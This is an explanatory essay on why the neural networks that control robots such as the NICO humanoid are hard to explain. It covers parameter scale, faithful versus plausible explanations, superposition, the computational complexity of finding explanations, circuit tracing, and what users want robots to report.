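# Explaining the neural modules inside robots: from millions of parameters to a reason for the current action

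## Neural modules in robots and what it means to explain one

Many robots now use neural networks to see, decide and move, whereas older robots followed rules that a programmer wrote. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants a computer has tuned on examples. A neural module is one trained network that does one job in a robot, such as detecting objects or producing arm movements. Explaining a neural module means telling a person why it produced its latest output, which in a robot eventually leads to physical movement.

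NICO is a child-sized humanoid that researchers at the University of Hamburg use to study how people and robots work together. Suppose a person across the table asks it for the lemon. NICO confirms the request, but then the LEDs in its face show surprise and it says that it cannot identify a lemon. The person can see the lemon on the table, so they ask which objects NICO does recognise and why the lemon is not one of them.

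An ordinary program runs NICO's overall behaviour. It combines a store of facts with either a sequence of commands or a state machine (a chart of states such as "waiting" and "grasping", with rules for moving between them). An engineer can open that program in the middle of the task and read that the request was "lemon" and that no detected object has that name. This is only part of the answer, because the list of detected objects came from a neural module that turned a camera image into names and positions. The engineer can't read that module the same way, since no line in it states what a lemon looks like. *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability* (Weber and Wermter, 2020) describes a similar failure, in which NICO grasps the wrong object, and gives two likely causes: the robot misunderstood the spoken command, or it misclassified the object. Because separate modules handle speech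 and sight, an engineer can at least inspect what passed between them and see which one went wrong.

An end-to-end network is a single network that turns raw sensor data into motor commands with no readable step in between. For example, one small network for NICO's arm takes a camera image and returns six joint positions. If the arm reaches for a peach, there is no list of objects to inspect, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to "peach" or "lemon".

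### What a network computes

A network works in layers, each of which takes a row of numbers and computes another row from it. Construction Physics, in a 2026 essay on the AI that controls robots, uses an example small enough to count: three input numbers, a middle layer of four neurons, two output numbers. With x for the input, h for the middle layer and y for the output, the whole network is

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

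y = W₂h + b₂

W₁ is a grid of 4 × 3 weights, and b₁ is a row of four more numbers, called biases. The "max" replaces every negative result with zero. Without this or another nonlinear step, the two layers would reduce to a single straight-line formula. W₂ holds 2 × 4 weights, and b₂ holds two biases. The weights and biases are the network's 26 parameters. The numbers in h are called activations.

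Training sets the detector's parameters, and they stay fixed while the robot acts. The detector computes new activations for every camera frame. Because the parameters are the same whether or not NICO finds the lemon, they cannot by themselves explain why it failed on a particular day.

Training starts from examples with known answers. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error with a loss function, such as the squared difference between the output and the right answer. It then calculates the gradient, which shows how fast the loss would rise if any one parameter increased slightly. The computer adjusts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process over many examples. In robotics, the right answer is often a movement that a person made by remote control. Google's workers, for example, steered 13 robots through more than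 130,000 performances of kitchen tasks over 17 months (Lee, 2026, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*), and no one wrote down a reason for any movement.

In robotics, a policy is the mapping from what a robot senses and is told to what it does. In NICO's lemon task, the program and the neural modules together make up the policy, while in an end-to-end robot the network is the policy.

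The large policies of recent years are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images, a plain-language instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles, and outputs a short run of movements. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Its main part is an image-and-language network of 4 billion parameters, trained on pictures and text before any robot data. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, uses the main network's activations to generate the movements. The robot often carries out only the beginning of a run before the VLA takes in new images and generates another. Some VLAs have no action expert. Google's RT-2, the 2023 model for which the company coined the name VLA, was a single network that output a row of numbers for the gripper's position, angle and opening, then received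 a new image and output another row.

### From millions of parameters to billions

A robot that works beside people should be able to tell them why a certain input led to its current action. But nobody can explain a model with millions of parameters directly in terms of its computations, and many models are now larger than that.

To pass the strict transparency test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), a model should be simple enough for a person to take its input and parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton doesn't define "reasonable", but argues that human limits allow it to vary by only a few orders of magnitude. Robot models have long exceeded that range. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied six policies, from ACT with 80 million parameters to OpenVLA-OFT with 7 billion. In August 2026 NVIDIA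 released the weights of Alpamayo 2 Super, a driving model with 34 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them in the action expert. The last column below assumes that a person does one multiplication a second without stopping and uses each parameter once. Real networks reuse most of their weights for every patch of the image and every word of the instruction, so the true times are much longer.

| Model | Parameters | Source for the size | One pass by hand |
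|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | Lee | 1.1 years |
| ACT | 80 million | Grant and colleagues | 2.5 years |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | Grant and colleagues | 14 years |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | Grant and colleagues | 95 years |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | Grant and colleagues | 222 years |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | NVIDIA | 1,077 years |

The Alpamayo models in the last row run in data centres, not in cars, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026). Developers use them as teachers, training a compact student model to imitate them, and the student goes into the vehicle. If the teacher gives a reason for its chosen path, that reason applies only to the teacher's choice, and the student may have learned to make the same turn on other grounds.

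Robot models also may not keep growing at this rate. The Decoder's *Xiaomi-Robotics-1 shows that more data beats bigger models* reports tests of models with 2 billion to 10 billion parameters, in which larger models did better but additional training data helped far more. This hardly matters for explanation, since even the smallest model in the table fails Lipton's test.

More time to trace the calculations would not solve the problem. Lipton's second test requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning of its own, and no one can state such a meaning for a single weight in an object detector. Lipton's tests also do not always favor programs over networks, because a long enough rule list or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. NICO's control program is readable partly because it is short.

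### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose NICO had said that a cup was hiding the lemon, when its detector had actually labelled the lemon a peach. The explanation would sound plausible, so the person would move the cup. That would change nothing, and the person would now have a wrong idea of what the robot can see.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes how the program made the prediction.

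They also show why user studies cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. A system could claim to highlight the words that drove a model's answer, but instead highlight random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use this system will make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights go together with correct answers, even though none of the highlights show what drove the model. Nor can people judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. So if people like a robot more or work better with it once it explains itself, that is evidence only about whether the explanations are plausible and useful.

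Interventions test an explanation better than observation alone. One test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe is to delete the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes. With a robot, one can run a similar test by moving objects on the table. Grant and colleagues started with a VLA that puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the robot put the soup on the floor. This showed that the obvious explanation, that the robot found the basket named in the command and aimed for it, was wrong. Watching successful attempts could not have revealed the error, because a robot that looks for the basket and a robot that repeats a memorised path move the same way as long as the basket stays where it was in training.

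Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no property. An explanation shorter than the computation has to leave something out, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and a critic can always find one. Judging by degree could show, for example, that a robot's account of its own grasping is dependable on a tidy table but worthless on a cluttered one.

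### Built in or added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the network has computed its output. The best-known kind for images is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the output. A built-in explanation comes from the model's own structure, as when a network must compute a readable quantity as a step toward choosing an action.

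*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against post-hoc explanations, which are separate from the model they explain. An explanation that matched the model completely would make the original model unnecessary. If it matches nine times in ten, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the listener cannot tell which. An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model computes them. In Rudin's example, a program forecasts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. An explanation that cites race could reproduce the forecasts quite well, even though the program never uses race. Saliency maps show which parts of an image a network relies on, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows two maps of the same photograph, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence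 for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

Rudin's remedy is to replace the black box with a model that people can read. Her example is a three-rule model for predicting reoffending, which uses age and past crimes and does as well as a proprietary system with more than 130 inputs. Robots are a harder case. Age and number of past crimes already mean something to people, whereas a camera supplies pixels, and Weber and Wermter argue that hand-written symbolic methods mostly can't handle perception in a messy environment. Rudin does think vision networks can be given some readable structure without losing accuracy, and this milder version of her advice is the one roboticists can follow.

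*LM-X* (2026), a VLA from a Shanghai robotics company and a subsidiary of China Telecom, is a recent attempt at an explainable neural module. Besides movement commands, it outputs an estimate of how far the task has visibly progressed, a prediction of the actions up to the next meaningful event, and the uncertainty of each movement command. The progress estimate feeds the event prediction, and both feed the part that generates movements, so they are part of the control process rather than descriptions of it from outside.

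That is an advantage over a commentary written afterwards, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. A network can receive a progress estimate that has little effect on its output. Researchers can test for this by altering the estimate and checking whether the arm's action changes. Also, a report such as "nearly finished, about to close the gripper, unsure of this movement" doesn't explain why the robot is closing the gripper on a peach.

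Post-hoc explanations still have some value. Lipton points out that people also explain their actions this way, and that their reasons are informative even though the brain is a black box. Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, note that post-hoc methods are practical because they do not depend on one robot's design and can be used on others. But because of this independence, the explanations may not follow the reasoning that led to the decision.

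### Who asks

The person who wants the lemon has a few seconds and no training in machine learning. A reason helps them if it suggests a next step, such as moving the lemon away from the peach or repeating the request. According to the survey *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), a VLA's inability to give its reasons erodes users' trust and hinders collaboration. A safety driver, who sits in a self-driving test car ready to take the wheel, has even less time. The driver needs to know, before the car acts, whether it has detected the cyclist, so even an excellent explanation is useless if it comes ten seconds later.

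Engineers can wait for an explanation, and they want more detail. NVIDIA presents Alpamayo's written reasons partly as a way to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or movement generation. For engineers, it matters more that an explanation identifies the right component than that it reads well.

Some people need an explanation after the robot has acted. Sado and colleagues describe a robot that returns from an exploration task and answers a supervisor's questions about which alternatives it considered, what it did and why, and where events departed from the plan. An accident investigator asks much the same questions with more at stake, and is closest to the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, because a convincing but false explanation could put the blame on the wrong component or person. The investigator may also be unable to examine the activations that produced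 the fatal movement. The parameters survive the accident, but the activations are gone a moment after the movement. They can be recovered only if the robot saved them, or saved its exact inputs and any random numbers that its action expert started from.

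## One grasp computed step by step, and why the arithmetic does not explain it

NICO's grasping network turns a camera image into six joint positions. It is small enough that an engineer can write out everything it computes for one image. *Neural End-to-End Self-learning of Visuomotor Skills by Environment Interaction* (Kerzel and Wermter, 2017) describes an early version. A later version from the same group has two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, two dense layers of 64 units (neurons) each, and the six outputs.

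The early version took a picture of 80 by 60 pixels, with red, green and blue values for each pixel, or 14,400 numbers in total. The figures below are based on the assumptions that the later version takes a picture of the same size and that its filters stop at the edge of the picture. Some networks add a border of zeros, called padding, so that filters can extend past the edge.

### From the picture to the arm

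A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the number underneath, adds up the products and a bias, and replaces a negative total with zero. Take a grey strip three pixels high and five wide, dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, and a filter with a bias of −1:

```
strip            filter
0 0 1 1 1        -1 0 1
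0 0 1 1 1        -1 0 1
0 0 1 1 1        -1 0 1
```

The filter fits in three places. At the left end, each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows add up to 3, and the bias lowers this to 2. One step to the right, each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the result is again 2. At the right end, each row gives (−1 × 1) + (0 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 0. Adding the bias gives −1, which the layer replaces with 0. The output is 2, 2, 0, so this filter responds where the picture gets brighter from left to right.

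NICO's first layer does the same in colour, with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights per filter:

a[i, j, f] = max(0, b[f] + Σ w[f, u, v, c] · x[i+u, j+v, c])

Here x is the picture, i and j give the position, f is the number of the filter, and the sum runs over three rows u, three columns v and three colours c. Each filter fits the picture at 78 × 58 positions, so the 32 filters produce 144,768 activations. The second layer applies the same formula to these activations, with c running over the first layer's 32 filters instead of three colours. Its own 32 filters each fit at 76 × 56 positions and produce 136,192 activations in total.

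In a dense layer, every unit has a weight for every incoming number. Writing a for the 136,192 activations in one long row, the rest of the network is

h = σ(W₃a + b₃)

k = σ(W₄h + b₄)

y = σ(W₅k + b₅)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The six numbers in y are joint positions on a scale from the smallest to the largest value in the training data. If the elbow ranged from −20 to 60 degrees in training, an output of 0.5 would mean 20 degrees.

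| Layer | Activations | Parameters | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 144,768 | 896 | 3,908,736 |
| Second convolution | 136,192 | 9,248 | 39,223,296 |
| First dense layer | 64 | 8,716,352 | 8,716,288 |
| Second dense layer | 64 | 4,160 | 4,096 |
| Output | 6 | 390 | 384 |
| Total | 281,094 | 8,731,046 | 51,852,800 |

The first dense layer holds 99.8% of the parameters, and its size depends on how large the picture is. Padding would raise the total number of parameters from 8.7 million to 9.8 million. The convolutions hold hardly any parameters but do 83% of the multiplications, because they use the same few weights at thousands of positions. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 600 days to compute a single grasp.

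### What the complete record leaves out

In Kerzel and Wermter's tests, NICO's most common error was to bring its hand down slightly too low and push the object away. An engineer could print every parameter, activation and product for a picture that led to this error. The printout would be complete and correct, and no explanation could be more faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but it would still not show why the hand was too low.

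Nothing on the printout stands for the object. Each input number is the amount of one colour in one pixel. Each activation from the second convolution depends on a patch of five by five pixels, which might contain part of the object's edge. The next layer mixes all 136,192 of these activations at once, so the network goes straight from tiny patches to sums over the whole picture. Kerzel and Wermter intended the convolutions to locate the object and the dense layers to learn the movement, but training penalised only wrong joint values. They mention the spatial representations that emerge in the hidden layers as a subject for research.

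The object's position may well be spread over the 64 units of a dense layer. An engineer could check by training a second, small program to read the position from those 64 activations. Success would show that the information is present, but the arm might not depend on it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about a network's internal features on a six-level scale. Reading a value accurately is level two. Level five requires changing the feature and seeing the behaviour change through the claimed pathway.

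One unit can also serve several purposes. Superposition means that a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, which in a single layer means more features than units. Shi and colleagues work through a minimal case, which is easy to restate with fruit. Let f₁ be 1 if there is a lemon on the table and 0 if there isn't, and let f₂ do the same for a peach. A single unit stores both as

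h = f₁ − f₂

so that 1 means a lemon, −1 a peach and 0 neither. The next layer can recover the lemon as max(0, h) and the peach as max(0, −h). This goes wrong only when both fruits are on the table, because h is then 0, as it is for an empty table. If each fruit independently appears in one picture out of 20, both appear in one out of 400. By Shi and colleagues' formula, the recovered values then account for about 95% of the variation in each feature. The best straight-line formula never gets above 50%, so an engineer who tests only for straight-line relationships could wrongly conclude that the unit holds no reliable information about lemons.

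Small networks do learn such arrangements. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) trains one to store five features in two dimensions. When the features are often present together, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When they are rare, toy networks of this kind store more features than they have dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that when features outnumber neurons, some neurons have to respond to several features.

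A unit that responds to several things does not prove superposition, however. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored in two units, one each. Rotating this arrangement by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both features, although each feature could have its own unit and no information is lost. NICO's grasping network could easily be like this. It handles only one kind of object on a table, so a few numbers for the position might be enough, and 64 units leave plenty of room. Superposition is more likely in a VLA that has to handle a whole household. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures by rewriting activations as a few items from a long learned list.

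Even a unit with one clear meaning has no fixed effect on the arm. Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer adds 1 to the sum for the elbow. If the rest of the sum is 0, the output rises from 0.50 to 0.73, but if the rest is 4, it rises only from 0.982 to 0.993. For a joint with a range of 100 degrees, the same contribution moves the arm by 23 degrees in the first case and about one degree in the second. The printout contains all the numbers behind this, but a label such as "bends the elbow by 20 degrees" would be wrong for most pictures.

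The order of the units is arbitrary too. Swap two units in a dense layer, together with the weights into and out of them, and the network's output stays the same, because the next layer adds the same numbers in a different order. For unit j with incoming weights wⱼ, bias bⱼ and outgoing weight vⱼ, and for any reordering π,

Σ v_π(j) σ(w_π(j) · x + b_π(j)) = Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

Sixty-four units have 64! = 64 × 63 × … × 1 orderings, or about 1.3 × 10⁸⁹. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes a significant part of the redundancy in networks' parameters to symmetries like this one. According to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), reordering works with any activation function, including NICO's sigmoid. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that the possibilities multiply from layer to layer, so NICO's two dense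 layers together have about 1.6 × 10¹⁷⁸ equivalent arrangements. In the convolutions, which use max(0, z) instead of the sigmoid, you can also double a filter's weights and bias and halve the next layer's weights on its output without changing the result, so a large weight there need not be an important one.

An engineer can study unit 17 of one particular network for as long as they like, because its job there stays the same. But if they retrain the network, that job may go to unit 52 or to no single unit, in which case their notes on unit 17 will no longer apply. Two robots could also grasp in exactly the same way even though printouts of their computations look completely different. An explanation in terms of the object and the arm would fit both robots.

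A person most wants to know what to change, such as whether to move the object or take away the red ball beside it. The answer depends on what the network would compute for pictures it has not received, and the printout covers only one picture. The gradient, the rate at which an output changes with each pixel, describes the effect of tiny changes, but taking away a ball changes many pixels by a large amount at once. Saliency maps of this network, which also start from gradients, show which parts of the picture mattered but not what the output would have been for another picture.

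The engineer can run a new experiment by editing the picture and running the network again, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. But the printout doesn't help the engineer choose which edit to try, and there are too many possible pictures to try them all. With 256 brightness levels for each input number, the number of possible pictures has 34,679 digits.

### Whether a shorter description exists

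Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that it may be impossible to reduce the printout to something readable if the network does complicated things. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn to understand such code. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

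Lillicrap and Kording argue that a description can only be as short as the task allows. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. There is no known short set of rules for playing Go well, and however many rules someone writes down, the ones left out still matter a lot. Lillicrap and Kording think recognising everyday objects is more like Go, because most of the knowledge it requires is of particulars that nobody could work out from a general principle. Balloons, for example, are made of rubber or foil and are often found in the hands of children and clowns. They also point out that researchers had trouble shrinking networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 parameters, and that people couldn't understand the shrunken networks either. They conclude that the best available way to understand a trained network is to understand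 its architecture, goal, learning rule and data.

In Kerzel and Wermter's version of NICO's training, a person first guided the robot's arm around the table for 30 seconds. The robot then put an object down at a random spot, moved its hand out of the way, took a picture and stored it with the joint angles. It repeated this 500 times, taking about 30 seconds each time. Training reduced the squared error in the angles, and with 400 samples the robot could grasp the object at more than 85% of 42 test positions. An engineer who wants to improve the network needs to know all this, but the procedure is the same for every grasp, so it can't explain why one failed and the next succeeded.

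Lillicrap and Kording call their argument a conjecture. They allow that someone may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. They suggest that such a language would be useful if a programmer could use it to write a good image recogniser without training a network. They also accept that short models work where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps a person's gaze steady when the head moves.

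NICO's task looks closer to the eye reflex than to Go. The training pictures show one object on a table and differ mainly in where it stands, so the 8.7 million parameters can hardly reflect millions of separate facts about the world. The task also has a short solution, which Kerzel and Wermter describe as the conventional one, of finding the object's position and then calculating the joint angles that bring the hand there. But the network could arrive at similar angles differently, for example by blending the angles from training pictures that resemble the current one.

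The conjecture is about the whole network, but the person at the table is asking about one action. A Go program may have no short description even though its latest move has a short justification, such as saving a group of stones. The difficulty is finding the short reason and being sure it is right.

### How hard it is to find a short reason

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) works out how much computing it takes to answer certain questions about a single decision. The models it studies take a list of yes-or-no facts and return yes or no. For NICO, the facts might include "object on the left" and "red ball present", and the decision might be whether to reach left. In the table, "fast" means computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

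| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these facts guarantee it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With these facts fixed, how many possible inputs get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

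For NP-complete problems, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no one knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. For coNP-complete problems, a computer can instead quickly check a "no" answer. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions and are probably harder. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem in one step. The explanation "I reached left because the object was on the left, and nothing else mattered" answers the third question in the table, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks. That question is hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider readable.

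These results apply more narrowly than the labels suggest. They concern exact answers for networks with yes-or-no inputs, a yes-or-no output and hidden layers that use max(0, z), whereas NICO's network takes colour values, uses sigmoids in its dense layers and returns six joint positions. They also describe the worst case, which Barceló and colleagues list among the limits of their work. Some networks must be hard to explain if the usual assumptions hold, but a particular trained network may be easy. The difficulty also depends on how many facts an engineer uses to describe the table. With only 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million possible scenes, and a computer can run a network as small as NICO's on a picture of each, but every further fact doubles the number of scenes.

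Much of the difficulty comes from inputs whose effects depend on one another. A neural additive model avoids this by giving each input its own small network and adding up the results. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a decision then takes a number of checks that grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, although each check can be slow. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves that once each small network takes a few inputs together, the problem is in the worst case as hard as for neural networks in general, even if the number of inputs per network is capped.

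Refaeli and colleagues also found two ways to make the search manageable. One is to use models whose groups of inputs overlap only a little. The other is to require a stricter kind of explanation, which must hold even when the worst values for the open inputs are chosen separately for each group, so that a shared input can have different values in different groups. In one of their examples, two groups share an input with two settings. One setting gives −2 + 3 and the other 3 − 2, so the total is 1 either way and the decision is safe. The stricter test takes the lowest value from each group, gets −2 − 2 = −4 and rejects the explanation. It therefore sometimes requires more facts than necessary, but any explanation that passes is certain to be correct. On nine benchmarks, their methods produced much smaller explanations than earlier algorithms, often in less time.

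An engineer may prefer to ask which units in the network produced the grasp. NICO's dense layers have 128 units and therefore about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies the search for circuits, subsets of units that do a particular job. Finding a circuit of limited size that reproduces the network's output for one input, with all other units switched off, is NP-complete. Finding one that works for every possible input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Making the network shallower does not remove the difficulty, nor does accepting an approximate answer in any of the five senses the paper considers.

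The proofs by Adolfi and colleagues treat each neuron as a separate part, cover networks made of dense layers, and again describe the worst case. Real trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against this. The difference between matching a network on one input and matching it on all inputs also helps explain why circuits often match the network on the test examples but fail on new ones.

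Some less ambitious searches are fast. A computer can quickly find every unit that responds strongly to all pictures in one set and weakly to all pictures in another, such as pictures with and without a red ball, if any exist. It can also quickly find a circuit that reproduces the output for one picture and includes at least one unit the circuit cannot do without. To do this, it can switch units off one after another until the output changes. The units still on just before the change form a circuit that reproduces the output, and the last unit switched off is essential to that circuit. The circuit may still contain many superfluous units, however, and switching units off in a different order may produce a different circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automatic method for finding circuits, which removes one component at a time, works well because it suits this easier problem.

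### Networks that people have taken apart

Despite these results, researchers have worked out how some small networks do their job. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace this work to the 1990s, when researchers extracted state machines from small recurrent networks. Later examples include networks that add whole numbers and networks that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that one modular arithmetic network uses a method a person can follow without looking at its weights. The network turns each number into angles, combines the angles with the trigonometric formulas for sums, and gets the answer from the result.

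Networks trained on tasks like modular addition give reason to think that short descriptions are sometimes possible. Such a network may only memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly begin to get new ones right. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the network's internal complexity usually falls at this point, as if a more compact solution had replaced the memorised cases. But modular addition has an exact rule, and the researchers knew it before they looked. Grasping one object on a table also has a short solution, so NICO's network would be a reasonable candidate for the same analysis, whereas a network that empties a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen would not.

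Research on language models usually tries to explain one behaviour at a time. By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and in 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing. The method uses a replacement model, trained to approximate the original's internal activity with many features, only a few of which are active at once. For a given prompt, researchers trace which active features strengthened or weakened which others, through to the model's next word. The result is a diagram of the steps leading to one output, which is close to what a person asking about one grasp would need.

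However, the diagram describes the replacement model rather than the original network. Barez and colleagues warn that the replacement may miss some of the original's circuits or contain extra ones. Even if a tracing of NICO's network showed no path from the red ball to the elbow, the ball could still be causing the network to move the arm to one side. Researchers can test a diagram by changing the corresponding activity in the original network. A 2026 paper by Arora and colleagues reports that circuits in language models are already sparse at the level of individual neurons, which may offer a way around the problem.

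As of November 2026, Barez and colleagues judge that the field has found circuits for particular tasks and can use them to alter behaviour, but that many behaviours remain only partly explained. The methods also work less well on inputs unlike those used to develop them, and are hard to apply to the largest models.

A further problem for robots is that most of these tools are for transformers, the type of network behind language models. Modern research on circuits began with a convolutional image recogniser, but the methods for transformers do not carry over directly to convolutional networks such as NICO's, and there are still few large-scale studies of modern convolutional networks. Barez and colleagues also find little mechanistic understanding of diffusion models, which produce an output by removing noise step by step. Several VLAs have action experts that generate arm movements in this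 or a closely related way, so tracing how such a VLA processes an instruction may still not explain the movement itself.

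## What users, law and standards ask a robot to report

Before choosing a method for looking inside a robot's networks, an engineer needs to know what people should learn from the result. One way to find out is to collect the questions people would ask a robot. Another is to read the laws and technical standards that describe what a manufacturer should provide.

### What people want to know

In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would want to ask a household robot. The participants wrote their questions after watching short videos of robots cooking, folding clothes or tidying up, and reading lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. One researcher sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second researcher also sorted 96 of them and agreed with the first on 79%.

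| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | What kind of ingredients did you put in the salad? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you do that faster? |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? |
| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |
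| How the robot knew something | 6.4% | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? |
| Beliefs, opinions and emotions | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? |
| Possible problems | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
| How the robot decided | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How do you see the objects around you? |

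The instructions called for questions that would require the robot to explain itself, but only about one in ten was a why-question. Questions about how the robot knew something or how it decided something are also requests for reasons. Together with the why-questions, they make up just over a fifth of the total.

The salad question sounds easier than a why-question because a robot could answer it from a log of its actions. *Interpretability of a Service Robot* (Perera and Veloso, 2018) proposed this for the CoBot service robots, which keep log files while they work. But an end-to-end network's log contains only camera images, instructions and motor commands. Another program would have to recognise the walnuts in the images before the robot could name them.

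A language model can produce a fluent answer even when the robot has kept no log. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that such answers may follow likely patterns of language and have nothing to do with what the robot did. They want engineers to use the dataset to decide what a robot should record.

The participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was for a robot to be able to answer each of their questions. Questions about possible problems rated highest, with an estimated average of 4.01. Why-questions rated second to last, at 3.58, just above questions about beliefs and emotions. This is weak evidence against explaining causes, because the gap is less than half a point and most of the scenes showed a robot succeeding. People have more reason to ask why when a robot fails, for example when it can't find a lemon that is in plain view.

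What people ask also depends on their experience with robots and what they already know about the task. Participants with little experience of robots asked more about what had happened and what was in the room, while experienced ones asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions. Task details accounted for 36% of questions about the written lists but 16% of questions about the videos, where people could see those details. Nobody in the study was in a room with a robot, so the results are a better guide to the range of questions than to how often each would come up at NICO's table.

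### Contrastive and what-if questions

A contrastive question asks why one thing happened and not another. One participant asked why the robot had packed an orange and not another fruit. In the dataset, 28% of why-questions name the alternative. Wachowiak and colleagues note that, according to research on explanation, people expect a comparison even when they don't name one. They suggest the robot could work out the likely alternatives from the other fruit on the table.

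A good answer depends on the alternative in the user's question, even when the robot's movement is the same. If NICO picks up a peach, "Why the peach and not the lemon?" is about how it tells fruit apart, while "Why did you pick up the peach and not wait for me?" is about the program that decides when to start.

A contrastive question can also shorten the answer. Imagine a detector that gives each label a score by adding up three contributions, and that is choosing between two labels for one yellow object:

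| Label | Colour | Outline | Surface | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3.8 |
| Lemon | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Colour contributes the most to the peach score, so it would come first in a list of the most important evidence, but it contributes just as much to the lemon score. The peach score is 1.0 higher, and the outline accounts for all of that difference. "Because it is yellow" would therefore be a poor answer to someone asking why the detector didn't choose "lemon". Real detectors rarely add up their evidence this neatly, but in them too, evidence for a label isn't always evidence for it over another label.

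A what-if question asks what the robot would do, or would have done, in a different situation. The dataset contains 77 of them, all about difficulties or changed circumstances. Some what-if questions are about an action that has just happened, such as whether NICO would have found the lemon without the red ball beside it. If the robot saved the picture, an engineer can check by editing out the ball.

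Questions about the future, such as "What would you do if I fell down?", are harder to answer. There is no saved picture to edit, and the answer is a series of actions, each of which changes what the robot sees next. A robot with a written rule for falls can report it. For a learned policy, which has no such rule, engineers would have to simulate the fall, and the answer would be only as good as the simulation.

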